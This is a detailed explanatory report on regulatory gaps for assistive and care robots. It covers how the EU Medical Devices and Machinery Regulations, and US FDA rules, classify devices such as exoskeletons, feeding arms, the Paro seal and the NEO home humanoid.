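# Regulatory gaps for assistive robots in homes and care settings

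## Assistive robots and the laws that might apply to them

Assistive robots help people with daily activities, mobility, monitoring or company, at home or in a care setting. Some help physically, by lifting a patient out of bed, holding up someone with weak legs, or bringing a spoon to the mouth. Others, which roboticists call socially assistive robots, help through conversation, prompting or companionship. The people they help are mostly old, ill or disabled, and often neither bought the robot nor operate it. For example, a care home buys a lifting robot and a nurse steers it, while the resident being lifted may have had no say in the decision to use it.

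The European Union has no law written for assistive robots. It regulates them as products, and its product laws classify them mainly by the purpose the maker states. The same robot may therefore count as a medical device, a machine, a household appliance, a toy or an ordinary consumer product, and each category has its own tests and paperwork. *'Carebots' and the care crisis* (Florek, 2023), a report for the European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU), lists eleven EU laws that may apply to a care robot, from the Medical Devices Regulation to the Toy Safety Directive.

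### What is in use in 2026

Social robots are the furthest along, especially in care homes. Heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use* reports that Navel Robotics, a Munich start-up, was due to hand over its hundredth robot in March 2026, and that the company put the number in daily use in residential care at 100. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, describes a pilot of the same robot in two homes run by a large German non-profit provider in *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026). In California, UC Davis (2026) has started what it calls the first long-term, nurse-led US study of a humanoid companion, Abi, in dementia care.

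Assistive robots in private homes are mostly at the trial stage. Barcelona's city council has placed robots 1.35 metres tall with people in the early stages of cognitive decline (Ferrer and Waldersee, 2026, *Dancing robots bring support, company to Barcelona elderly*). University of New Hampshire researchers are testing a dementia-care robot in homes. One man felt that its reminders to do things he could manage himself were wearing away his independence, and some families did not want cameras indoors, so the team is looking at wearable sensors instead. China is working on a larger scale. Under a government programme for 2025 to 2027, described by China Daily, a company that tests in family homes must supply at least 200 robots to 200 families for at least six months. In Britain, the home-care company Cera says it is signing up one new local government a week for its care robots (Health Tech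 World, 2026, *Cera signs up one new local government every week*).

Florek judges that robots that do the heavy physical work of care have the weakest evidence of effectiveness and the poorest record of adoption of any type of assistive robot. Care workers don't seem to want them much either. In a Finnish survey of 3,800 workers that Florek cites, help with bathing, dressing and the toilet was the least welcome use of a robot.

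*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that makers will ship about 82,000 humanoid robots of all kinds this year, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024, but it describes the ones meant for homes as prototypes. The problem is reliability. The paper calculates that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes a day. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results from 30 homes that its humanoids had not seen before, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. That is fast progress, but the robots still failed nearly half the time. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries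 to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid because of problems with hands, durability and AI. The robot industry's own federation, the IFR, expects no mass adoption in private households in the near or medium term, according to its *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*.

### Four robots as test cases

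Categories are easier to judge against particular machines, so four robots will recur throughout.

The **walking exoskeleton** is a motorised frame that the user straps to the legs and hips. A photograph in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Sympathetic' humanoids at vanguard of robot solutions to elderly care* (2025) shows a man climbing the stairs of a nursing home in one. A clinic may use such a frame to retrain a patient's gait after a stroke, and an older person may use much the same frame to get to the shops. Most models fit only people about 150 centimetres or taller, which leaves out children and a fair number of older women.

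The **feeding arm** stands on the table and carries food from plate to mouth for someone who cannot use their own arms. Obi, My Spoon and Neater Eater are examples. Its attraction is privacy, since the user can eat without another person holding the spoon. The risk is that it moves a utensil to the face of someone who may be unable to turn away or push it off. People with more severe impairments also have fewer ways to control the arm.

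**Paro** is a companion robot in the form of a furry baby seal. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology began developing it in the 1990s, and it went on sale in Japan in 2005 and in Europe and the United States in 2009, for around €6,000. Florek notes that most owners in Japan are individuals who keep it as a pet, while in Europe and the US it is almost entirely an institutional tool for people with dementia. Denmark has adopted it most widely, with Paros in 80% of its municipalities. Despite these sales, it is unclear whether Paro works. Florek cites three studies, from Australia, Japan and Denmark, that found no difference between Paro and a soft toy, or between Paro switched on and off.

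The fourth robot is **NEO**, a general-purpose humanoid from the company 1X. It took 10,000 preorders in five days in October 2025, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), which promised the first deliveries before the end of 2026 and said the robots then leaving the factory were going to 1X's own staff for testing at home. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. It has two cameras and several microphones. When a newspaper reporter tried it in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, and Fortune (2025) explained that for complicated chores an owner would have to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset control its body and cameras. 1X sells NEO for housework, but a frail owner could also ask it for physical support.

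### How a robot reaches the EU market

Most EU product laws follow the same pattern, which starts with the maker rather than a public authority. The maker of the feeding arm, for example, might treat it as a machine.

1. The maker works out which laws apply. Several may apply at once, for instance one for the moving parts and another for the radio module.
2. Each of those laws contains essential requirements, which are safety duties stated as goals. A machine must not start unexpectedly, for example, and its moving parts must not injure anyone. The law gives no figure for how hard a spoon may press against a lip.
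3. Harmonised standards supply figures of that sort. The European Commission asks one of three standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a technical standard, often on the basis of an international one, and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume that the product meets the essential requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary. A maker who ignores it has to prove safety by other means, which usually costs more and leaves more room for dispute.
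4. Next comes conformity assessment. The maker analyses the risks, tests the product and compiles a technical file. For many products the maker does all of this alone. For riskier ones the law brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to examine the design or the maker's quality system, and which the maker pays.
5. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which may then go on sale in every member state.
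6. After that, national market surveillance authorities can ask for the file, test samples, and order a repair, a withdrawal or a recall.

A CE mark is the maker's statement that the product meets the laws that apply to it. It is not a licence, and if the maker assessed the robot itself, no outsider need have examined it. The mark also doesn't show which laws the maker thought applied, and this matters a good deal for Paro.

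Three EU regulations are the main ones that apply to assistive robots. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 covers products that the maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment of disease. It requires clinical evidence and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, assessment by a notified body. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces an older directive, covers most powered equipment with moving parts and leaves much of the assessment to the maker. The General Product Safety Regulation, also of 2023, requires consumer products to be safe in any respect that more specific EU law does not cover. It does not involve a CE mark.

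### Four kinds of regulatory gap

People who write about robots and law often complain of "gaps", but they use the word for at least four different problems. A remedy for one may be useless for another.

Sometimes no rule applies. Product safety law developed around burns, cuts and electric shocks, and lawyers have traditionally read "safety" to mean physical safety. If a woman with dementia becomes so attached to a robot that she is distraught when the care home sends it for repair, it is hard to identify a duty that its maker has breached. In 2020 the European Commission suggested, in a passage that Florek quotes, that the EU might consider explicit duties on makers of humanoid robots to take account of "immaterial harm" to vulnerable users, including older people in care. The Commission probably would not have suggested this if such a duty clearly existed already.

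In other cases, a rule exists but was made for something else. The clearest example is Paro, a robotic seal that costs about €6,000. Working from a declaration of conformity for the robot, Florek found that in the EU it appears to be certified only under the Low Voltage Directive and the Toy Safety Directive. Toy law is designed to protect children at play, so it covers small parts that a toddler might swallow but not whether the robot calms an agitated man of 85. Conversely, the Joy for All pets, which cost about €100, began as a mainstream children's toy and now have a second market as therapeutic robots for people with dementia.

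A third fault is inconsistency, where physically identical devices fall under different rules. An exoskeleton sold for rehabilitation falls under medical-device law, but the same hardware sold to make walking less tiring may fall under machinery law, with a different assessment and possibly no outside check. Treatment can also differ between countries. US regulators, for example, have classed Paro as a medical device in the middle risk class since 2009.

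Finally, a rule may cover a risk but have little effect because there is no usable standard for applying it or nobody to enforce it. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, states that children, older people and pregnant women need special consideration but sets no specific requirements for them, so the maker of a feeding arm has to guess how much force is safe for an 80-year-old's gums. Enforcement is weakest after the robot is sold. A care home that starts using a companionship robot for therapy has changed the robot's purpose, and Florek could not identify what mechanism, if any, would catch this.

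These faults can overlap in one product. Paro arguably shows all four.

### The 2021 classification and its complaint

Much of the confusion starts with the names, before any law is considered. Engineers, standards committees and makers use "care robot", "therapy robot", "service robot" and "assistive robot" for overlapping sets of machines. *On Healthcare Robots*, by Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), two legal scholars at Leiden University, proposes a classification based on the robots' purpose, place of use and features. It draws on research articles, web pages and product catalogues collected between March and July 2020. The paper defines assistive robots by how they help, as service robots that assist a user "through physical or social interaction". The last column below adds the four test cases.

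| Category | Subgroup | Typical members | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robots | | Systems that support a surgeon | |
| Socially assistive robots | Therapy | Robots for dementia or autism therapy | Paro |
| | Care | Companions, robot pets, basic assistance | Paro |
| Physically assistive robots | User support | Exoskeletons, walking aids, feeding robots | Exoskeleton, feeding arm |
| | Task performance | Nursing assistants, feeding robots | Feeding arm, NEO |
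| | Rehabilitation | Exoskeletons, orthoses | Exoskeleton |
| | Body part replacement | Robotic prostheses | |
| Healthcare service robots | | Delivery, disinfection and telepresence robots | |

None of the four robots fits a single category. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch list exoskeletons under both support and rehabilitation, as they acknowledge in a note, and feeding robots under both support and task performance. NEO is even harder to classify. They observe that a robotic nurse is physically assistive when it lifts a patient, socially assistive when it talks, and a service robot when it only brings medicine, and they warn that fixed categories will probably not work for such machines. A home humanoid could fall into all three categories in one morning. Their survey also ended in the summer of 2020, before anyone could order a home humanoid.

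The paper's table has held up less well than the complaint that comes with it, which is that similar robots fall under different rules. The paper's example is two products from one company, ReWalk. It describes the ReWalk exoskeleton as a personal care robot and the ReStore, a soft suit for stroke patients, as a medical device for use inside a clinic. The paper argues that the two do very similar things but the law treats them differently, so the user's safety depends on "the end goal of the producer".

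The example is a poor one because both products count as medical devices, at least in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration authorised ReWalk's personal exoskeleton as one in 2014. The complaint is still valid, though, and Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch give better examples among social robots. One is Pleo, a toy dinosaur that researchers have used in a study with autistic children and as emotional support for older people in nursing homes, with none of the safeguards that medical-device law would have required.

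Sorting devices by purpose makes some sense for checking makers' claims, but gives little reason to check physical safety differently. A maker who promises recovery from a stroke is making a medical claim, and patients who commit months of therapy to it deserve clinical evidence. A maker who promises only an easier walk to the kitchen is not making a medical claim, and a clinical trial would add a cost that the buyer ends up paying. But a hip joint motor that bends a leg too far does the same damage whatever the maker promised. If anything, the physical risk is greater for the home user, who may be alone, than for the stroke patient, who has a therapist standing by.

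## When an assistive robot counts as a medical device

In the EU, a robot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The strength of its motors, how ill its users are and what it actually does for them do not determine whether it qualifies.

The definition is in Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR. It covers any instrument, appliance, software or other article that the manufacturer intends people to use for at least one specific medical purpose. These are the purposes on its list that matter for robots:

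- diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease
- diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of an injury or disability, or compensation for one
- investigation, replacement or modification of the anatomy or of a bodily process

A robot can meet this definition by compensating for a disability, even if it treats nothing. This is why the examples in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) include wheelchairs and eyeglasses. A Luxembourg government page, santesecu.public.lu's *Medical devices*, adds crutches and hearing aids. The definition does not list old age, so a robot for people who tire easily or live alone has no medical purpose until its maker connects it with a disease, an injury or a disability.

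Article 2(12) defines intended purpose by what the maker says on the label, in the instructions for use, in "promotional or sales materials or statements", and in the clinical evaluation. A disclaimer in small print therefore does not necessarily cancel a health claim on the website. The intended purpose does not change if a nurse uses the robot as therapy or a university publishes a trial of it on stroke patients, because only the maker's statements count.

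The regulation also has a wellness exclusion, but it mentions only software. Under Recital 19, as reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software for general purposes is not a medical device, even in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. The maker of a step-counting app can rely on this, but the maker of a motorised frame that holds up a person's body cannot, at least not directly. That maker has to show that none of the purposes listed in the definition of a medical device applies to the frame.

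### What each risk class costs the maker

Every medical device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the maker collects and assesses data on whether the device is safe, works as promised, and delivers any clinical benefit the maker claims. The maker must also monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. The device's risk class, which is based on its intended purpose and inherent risks, determines how much outside review this work receives.

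| Class | Risk | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | The maker assesses the device alone, except in special cases such as sterile devices |
| IIa | Low to medium | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file of a sample device from each category |
| IIb | Medium to high | The same, but with a sample from each narrower group of similar devices |
| III | High | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the file of every device, and the maker normally has to run a clinical investigation |

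For devices above class I, makers keep paying for compliance after the first certificate. The notified body audits them at least once a year, and they must renew the certificate at least every five years. Very few notified bodies existed when the MDR took effect in 2021, so makers faced long queues. The European Commission now counts 51, but its evaluation of the law still found that the benefits come at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs".

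A powered device's class depends largely on what it does to the body. A therapeutic device that administers energy to the body or exchanges energy with it is in class IIa, or class IIb if it could do so in a hazardous way. Most other powered devices are in class I. A gait-training exoskeleton is probably in at least class IIa because its motors push the patient's legs. EU guidance puts electric wheelchairs and patient hoists in class I, and a feeding arm is most likely in class I too.

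A robot that lifts a frail person out of bed could therefore be a medical device and still reach the market without an outside check, based only on the maker's own declaration that it meets the requirements. The line between class I and class IIa also matters for the AI Act, which treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if a notified body has to assess the device.

### The judgments on intended purpose

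The leading case concerns a measuring instrument rather than a robot. The Dutch company BioSemi sold Active Two, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A German competitor, Brain Products, argued that BioSemi could not sell it without certifying it as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use.

The 1993 directive that preceded the MDR listed "investigation" of a physiological process among the purposes that made a product a medical device, and Active Two plainly did that. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice whether this alone made it a medical device. In *Brain Products* (2012), the EU Court ruled that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The judges cited sports equipment that measures how the body is working, and saw no reason to require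 medical certification for it. The MDR now makes this requirement explicit by placing the whole list under the words "specific medical purposes".

The dispute then went back to Germany, where the Federal Court added a limit. According to Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*, a maker may restrict a product to certain purposes only if the restriction is comprehensible and not arbitrary. Otherwise, the court looks at the product's objective purpose.

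*Snitem* (2017) dealt with software that helps doctors prescribe. The program compared a patient's data with the proposed medicines and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The EU Court held that this function made the software a medical device, even though it never touches the patient. But use in a medical context is not enough, and the maker must also intend the software for a medical purpose. The court assessed each function separately, so a module that only stores records is not a medical device, even if another module in the same program analyses them and does qualify.

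Both EU judgments interpret the 1993 directive. Ebers notes that the EU Court has never had to decide a case in which a maker seemed to be evading the law.

### Ebers's argument about labels

Ebers, who teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, argues from these rules that many care robots do not receive proper scrutiny.

1. Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker states, not on what the product can objectively do.
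2. The medical label is expensive, so makers have a reason to avoid it. They can present a robot as a lifestyle product, or as a product for the care of older people that neither diagnoses nor cures anything.
3. A robot affects the body and mind of the person it helps in the same way whatever its label.
4. Robots with the same effects, and the same risks, therefore face very different checks, and some escape medical scrutiny altogether.

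Under current law, whether a robot counts as a medical device does depend on what its maker says it is for, and *Brain Products* directly supports this. But Ebers concedes that the maker's freedom has limits, which raises the question of how many robots each limit would catch.

The MDR's duty to inform requires makers to state who a device is for, what conditions it is for and when people should not use it, so they cannot omit known risks. This protection is limited because the duty applies only to products that are already medical devices. The maker of a rehabilitation exoskeleton must include a warning for patients with brittle bones, but the MDR does not require that warning from a maker who denies any medical purpose.

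The German bar on arbitrary purposes goes further because it applies to a maker's denial of a medical purpose. It would cover a maker whose stated purpose makes no sense for the product, but not a robot that has a believable everyday use as well as a medical one, as most assistive robots do. Courts in other member states also need not follow the German ruling. Ebers suggests that the EU Court might one day use its doctrine against the abuse of rights to stop evasion, but this is not yet a rule.

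Ebers does not discuss a further limit. Under Recital 8 of the MDR, national authorities decide case by case whether a product falls under the regulation, and the Commission can decide for the whole EU, on its own initiative or at a member state's request. Both can read the maker's website and reject the maker's account of the product. They must still apply the same definition, so they cannot classify a product as a medical device just because it is risky.

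The Commission's findings on cost make the claim about motives plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ebers writes that more and more manufacturers avoid the medical label, but gives no count and names no robot whose maker has done so. Manufacturers also have a reason to seek the label, because health insurers pay for medical devices. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for personal exoskeletons in 2024, at around $91,000 each, and it does not pay for leisure equipment. The maker of a robot at that price probably wants the medical label. The maker of a $500 companion robot has much less to gain from it, because families and care homes pay for these robots themselves.

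Machinery and consumer safety law still apply to care robots that are not classed as medical devices, so Ebers goes too far in concluding that a large number of care robots "remain unregulated". But the makers of these robots do not have to provide clinical data showing that they work, or report incidents to the medical device authorities. They also avoid a check by a notified body under the MDR, which would have been required only if the robot had been in class IIa or above. The argument is therefore strongest for robots where the missing clinical evidence matters, such as one that people buy to calm someone with dementia, and for those that would otherwise have needed an outside check, such as an exoskeleton.

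### One exoskeleton, four advertisements

Suppose a company sells identical walking exoskeletons in boxes that differ only in the sentence printed on the front.

| What the maker writes | Purpose in the definition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Retrains your walking after a stroke" | Treatment of a disease | Medical device |
| "Helps people with paralysed legs to stand and walk" | Compensation for a disability | Medical device |
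| "Lowers your risk of a fall" | None, on a literal reading | Uncertain |
| "Takes the effort out of stairs and long walks" | None | Not a medical device |

The MDR lists prevention as a medical purpose only for disease. For injury and disability, it lists diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A broken hip is an injury, so an exoskeleton advertised only as preventing broken hips from falls does not clearly have a medical purpose. If the maker adds that it is for people with Parkinson's disease, whose symptoms make them fall, an authority would have a much better case for calling it a medical device.

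The maker who promises easier stairs is probably safe from the German ruling too. The stated purpose is comprehensible because healthy hikers and tired commuters might well buy such a frame. That purpose would be harder to accept if the company sold the frame only through stroke clinics, or if its software had a setting for one paralysed leg. Using both the stroke and the stairs advertisements for the same frame would not exempt the maker from the medical device requirements, since Article 1(3) makes a product with medical and non-medical purposes meet both sets of requirements.

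Annex XVI of the MDR lists products that the regulation covers even though they have no medical purpose, because they work like medical devices and carry similar risks. Coloured contact lenses, dermal fillers and lasers for hair removal are on the list. Under Article 1(5), the European Commission can add new groups of products if they resemble medical devices already on the market in their characteristics and risks, and if health and safety justify it. A leisure exoskeleton with the same hardware as a rehabilitation model looks like a strong candidate. The Commission could add it without Parliament passing a new law, although Parliament or the Council could object.

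That would address the complaint about physical safety fairly well. For listed products, the Commission adopts common specifications on risk management and, where necessary, on clinical evaluation of safety. The maker would not have to prove a medical benefit that it does not claim.

### The feeding arm, Paro and NEO

The **feeding arm** is the easiest of the four to classify because, like a wheelchair, it compensates for a disability. Its buyers cannot use their own arms, and its maker can hardly advertise it without mentioning this. If the maker instead marketed it to people who want to type while they eat, the German court might call that purpose arbitrary.

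Under the MDR, a device is invasive if any part of it enters the body through an opening, so on a literal reading the feeding arm's spoon is invasive. The arm stays in class I because the spoon is in the mouth only briefly. These rules take into account how far a device goes into the body and for how long, but not how hard a motor might push the spoon. A notified body will therefore probably never assess the arm under the MDR, even though it is labelled a medical device. Ebers's argument about labels does not explain this gap, which would remain even if every maker described its products honestly.

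Whether Paro, the robotic seal, is a medical device depends on what its maker claims. It is one if the maker states that it reduces agitation in people with dementia, because that is a claim to alleviate the symptoms of a disease, but not if the maker offers it as a comforting companion. A care home that uses Paro for therapy does not change the maker's intended purpose. The MDR treats anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing medical device as its manufacturer, but that rule does not clearly cover a care home that uses a toy for therapy, because the toy was never a medical device.

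If Paro were marketed as a medical device, it would probably be in class I, because it is powered but delivers no therapeutic energy. No outside body would have to approve it, but its maker would have to write a clinical evaluation and show it to any authority that asked, which would be awkward because the evidence for Paro is weak. The Annex XVI route is less promising for Paro than for exoskeletons. It depends on a similar product being on the market as a medical device, and Paro itself appears to be on the EU market as a toy.

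NEO is not a medical device, because 1X sells it for housework. That remains true if an owner leans on it to get out of a chair or a care home buys ten of them. But *Snitem* suggests that a general-purpose robot could become medical one function at a time. A reminder to take tablets at eight o'clock does no more than an alarm clock would. But if NEO's software checks those tablets against the owner's other prescriptions and warns of a dangerous combination, it does almost exactly what the French prescribing software did. That function would be a medical device even if the rest of the robot were not, and a developer could add it through a software update to a robot already in someone's home.

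### How the United States draws the line

American law also starts from intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, devices include products intended to treat or prevent disease and products intended "to affect the structure or any function of the body". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for the maker's objective intent, which its regulations allow it to infer from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from the maker's words. In principle, this makes it harder for a maker to avoid device regulation with a disclaimer in the United States than in Europe.

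The FDA created a separate category for exoskeletons when it authorised the ReWalk, which is for people with spinal cord injuries. The category, "powered lower extremity exoskeleton", covers prescription devices that fit over paralysed or weakened limbs for medical purposes. They belong to class II, the middle of the three US classes, and the FDA's conditions for them are much closer to the actual risks than anything in the EU's classification rules. The maker must test the frame's durability, the battery, the software and the manual override, run clinical tests that take account of where people will use the device and how much supervision they need, and provide a training programme. Makers of later models generally have to show the FDA that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

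As in Europe, the words "for medical purposes" leave room to sell an assistive robot as a non-medical product, and companies already sell powered leg frames to American hikers as outdoor equipment. It is at least debatable whether such a frame should count as a device because it affects how the legs function.

Paro is also in class II, but in practice the difference between this status and European toy law is smaller than it sounds. The FDA treats Paro as a biofeedback device, which is exempt from review before sale if it runs on batteries, is available on prescription and is for relaxation training and muscle re-education. Paro appears to have entered the market by this route. If so, its class II status means that the maker has registered it and must follow the general rules on quality and incident reports, not that the FDA examined evidence that the seal calms people with dementia.

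Under its general wellness policy, reissued in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against low-risk products that are marketed only with wellness claims. These claims concern fitness, sleep, relaxation or stress, or how a healthy lifestyle can help people live with a chronic condition. A robotic pet marketed for company and relaxation fits easily within the policy. Claims to treat an anxiety disorder or to restore a function impaired by disease fall outside it. The 2019 edition's example of a claim to restore function was a prosthesis that lets amputees play basketball.

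The second condition matters most for physically assistive robots. A product is not low-risk if it is invasive or implanted, or if it uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA also considers whether it already regulates products of the same type, as it does with leg exoskeletons. A maker who called an exoskeleton a fitness product would therefore have a weak claim to the wellness policy, however careful the wording. The EU definition has no such condition. If a product's stated purpose is not medical, the definition excludes it even if it is dangerous, unless the Commission has put that type of product on the Annex XVI list.

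### The EU's proposed reform

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It wants to make the rules cheaper and more predictable for manufacturers, and estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 responses to its call for evidence, and consumer organisations sent one. The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considers the changes targeted simplifications that leave the law's aims intact.

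For a company with an exoskeleton in class IIa or IIb, the reform would change several things:

- The five-year limit on certificates would go, and the notified body would carry out periodic reviews instead of a full renewal.
- Makers could rely more on bench tests, computer simulation and data from equivalent devices.
- Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents, except for deaths, serious deterioration in someone's health and threats to public health.
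- The notified body could audit a maker with a good record every two years instead of every year, and would make unannounced visits only where there were grounds for concern.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also rewrite the classification rules. Therapeutic devices that exchange energy with the body would keep their current classes, so a rehabilitation exoskeleton would still need assessment by a notified body. The same rule would also cover powered products on the Annex XVI list. If the Commission added leisure exoskeletons to that list, they would probably fall into at least class IIa and need an outside check, even without a medical claim.

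On paper, the change for software would be bigger. Most medical software is now in class IIa or higher. Under the new Rule 11, it would start in class I and move up according to how serious the patient's situation is and how far the software steers treatment. As Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes, the main benefit of a lower class is that the maker no longer needs a notified body. It is unclear how much software would benefit, because output for a disease "in a non-serious situation" already goes into class IIa, which may leave little for class I. The industry association COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. How those terms are interpreted could determine whether anyone outside the company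 examines a home robot's medicine checker before it starts giving advice.

The reform deals mostly with how medical devices are regulated, and much less with which products count as medical devices. On that boundary, it mainly offers better coordination, with the European Medicines Agency helping national authorities on borderline cases. This could make decisions on a product like Paro more consistent across countries. If Ebers is right that cost drives makers away from the medical label, cheaper assessment should also bring some of them back, although to a regime with fewer checks than it has now. The Council of the EU's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, records broad support for the proposal, but also several governments' worries about regulatory gaps and the combined effect of the simplifications. Several governments also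 back the Commission's plan to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

In June, Parliament was aiming for a vote in early 2027. Its public health committee has since approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. Until they do, the 2017 rules determine what a robot's maker has to prove.

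## Machine, household appliance or general consumer product

An assistive robot with no medical purpose must still meet EU safety law before it goes on sale. It normally counts as a machine. If it counts as a household appliance instead, much shorter rules apply in place of the machinery rules. A general law on consumer products covers some of the remaining risks.

### What counts as a machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. A 2006 directive governs machines until then. Article 3(1) of the regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application" and with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort.

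Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the word "robot" plays no role in the regulation, but robots will regularly meet this definition. A leisure exoskeleton plainly meets it. The feeding arm does too, and although it is a medical device, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) requires its manufacturer to follow any machinery requirements that are more specific than the MDR's.

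NEO, the home humanoid, is slightly harder to classify because it has no single application, but it is probably still a machine. Its maker, 1X, could argue that a robot built to do almost anything is not built for anything specific. The regulation has a category for assemblies that cannot yet perform a specific application, but it covers only those intended to be built into other machinery, and NEO is not. The definition of a machine also includes one that lacks only the software for a use its maker foresees, so a humanoid that downloads its laundry-folding skill a month after delivery is a machine from the start.

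Even Paro, the robotic seal, meets the definition of machinery, since motors move its flippers and head. It can stay under toy law because the European Union's machinery regulation doesn't apply where a more specific law covers the same risks (recital 22). But EU law defines toys as products for children under 14 to play with. If an authority decided that Paro isn't a toy, the machinery regulation would probably apply, and its maker would have to consider the risk of trapped fingers more carefully.

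### The exclusion for household appliances

Article 2(2)(p)(i) of the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, but only insofar as they fall within the scope of one of two other laws.

- The Low Voltage Directive of 2014 covers electrical equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current or 75 to 1,500 volts of direct current. It deals mainly with shocks, heat and insulation, but its objectives include protection against non-electrical dangers "revealed by experience".
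- The European Union's *Directive 2014/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the Radio Equipment Directive, covers products that use radio waves to communicate or to locate things, so it covers any robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Despite its name it is also a safety law. Radio equipment must protect the health and safety of people and domestic animals, and it must meet the low-voltage objectives whatever its voltage.

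The reference to radio equipment is new. The 2006 directive, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2019), excludes household appliances only insofar as low-voltage law covers them. Products covered by the radio directive fall outside the low-voltage directive, so on a literal reading, a washing machine with Wi-Fi lost its exclusion and counted as machinery. Recital 18 of the new regulation uses washing machines as its example and excludes them again.

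An odd side effect of the repair is that adding a Wi-Fi chip that costs a few euros can take a household robot out of machinery law, even though its arms are unchanged. Without a radio, a robot that runs on a 48-volt battery with a separate charger falls under neither directive, so it is a machine. With Wi-Fi, it is radio equipment, and if it is also a household appliance, the exclusion applies.

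### Is a home humanoid a household appliance?

The regulation does not define "household appliance". The fullest official explanation is in the April 2024 edition of the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive. According to the guide, the term means equipment for "housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning, heating, cooling, cooking, etc." and machines for domestic personal care, such as hair dryers and shavers. Gardening machines, power tools for repairs in the home, and electrically operated beds and chairs remain machinery.

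There is a decent case that NEO qualifies for the exclusion. 1X sells it to private buyers for housework, and tidying and laundry are housekeeping in the ordinary sense. The guide's list is open-ended. Nothing in the exclusion limits it to simple or single-function products, and it comfortably covers robot vacuum cleaners, which move around the house by themselves. Under the guide, the maker's stated use also decides the matter, much as it does for medical purposes under the MDR.

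The case against treating a humanoid robot as a household appliance starts with what it can do besides housework. A robot vacuum cleaner is an appliance and a robot lawnmower is a machine, but a capable humanoid could vacuum the hall and then trim the hedge with electric shears. The appliances named in the guide all have a narrow job, and *Household appliances*, a page from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists similar products, such as blenders, refrigerators and electric toothbrushes. Someone who reads the exclusion as a list of familiar products would find nothing like NEO on it.

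The guide also requires the maker's statement to accurately reflect the product's foreseeable use. If 1X sells a human-sized robot to older people who live alone, some of them will hold on to it when they stand up. Supporting a person's weight is not housekeeping, and although it might count as "domestic personal care", that would stretch a category whose examples are hair dryers and shavers. It also seems strange that a humanoid that pulls someone out of an ordinary chair could be an appliance when a motorised chair that tips the same person to their feet is a machine.

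The new regulation's purpose seems to support covering household robots. Recital 12 gives the risks of machines that learn, move about and work in unstructured environments as a reason for updating the law. Excluding the robot that best fits this description because it also washes dishes would run against that purpose. However, the recital's example of an unstructured environment is a construction site, and lawmakers did not mention household robots in the exclusion, though they could have.

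The legal wording probably favours treating a humanoid as a household appliance if its maker advertises only tidying, laundry and dishes. That case weakens with each advertised task that is not housekeeping, and it most likely fails if the maker promises that the robot will steady an older person on the stairs. A cautious company would design to the machinery requirements anyway, because it could not easily rebuild the robot's arms if an authority later classified it as a machine.

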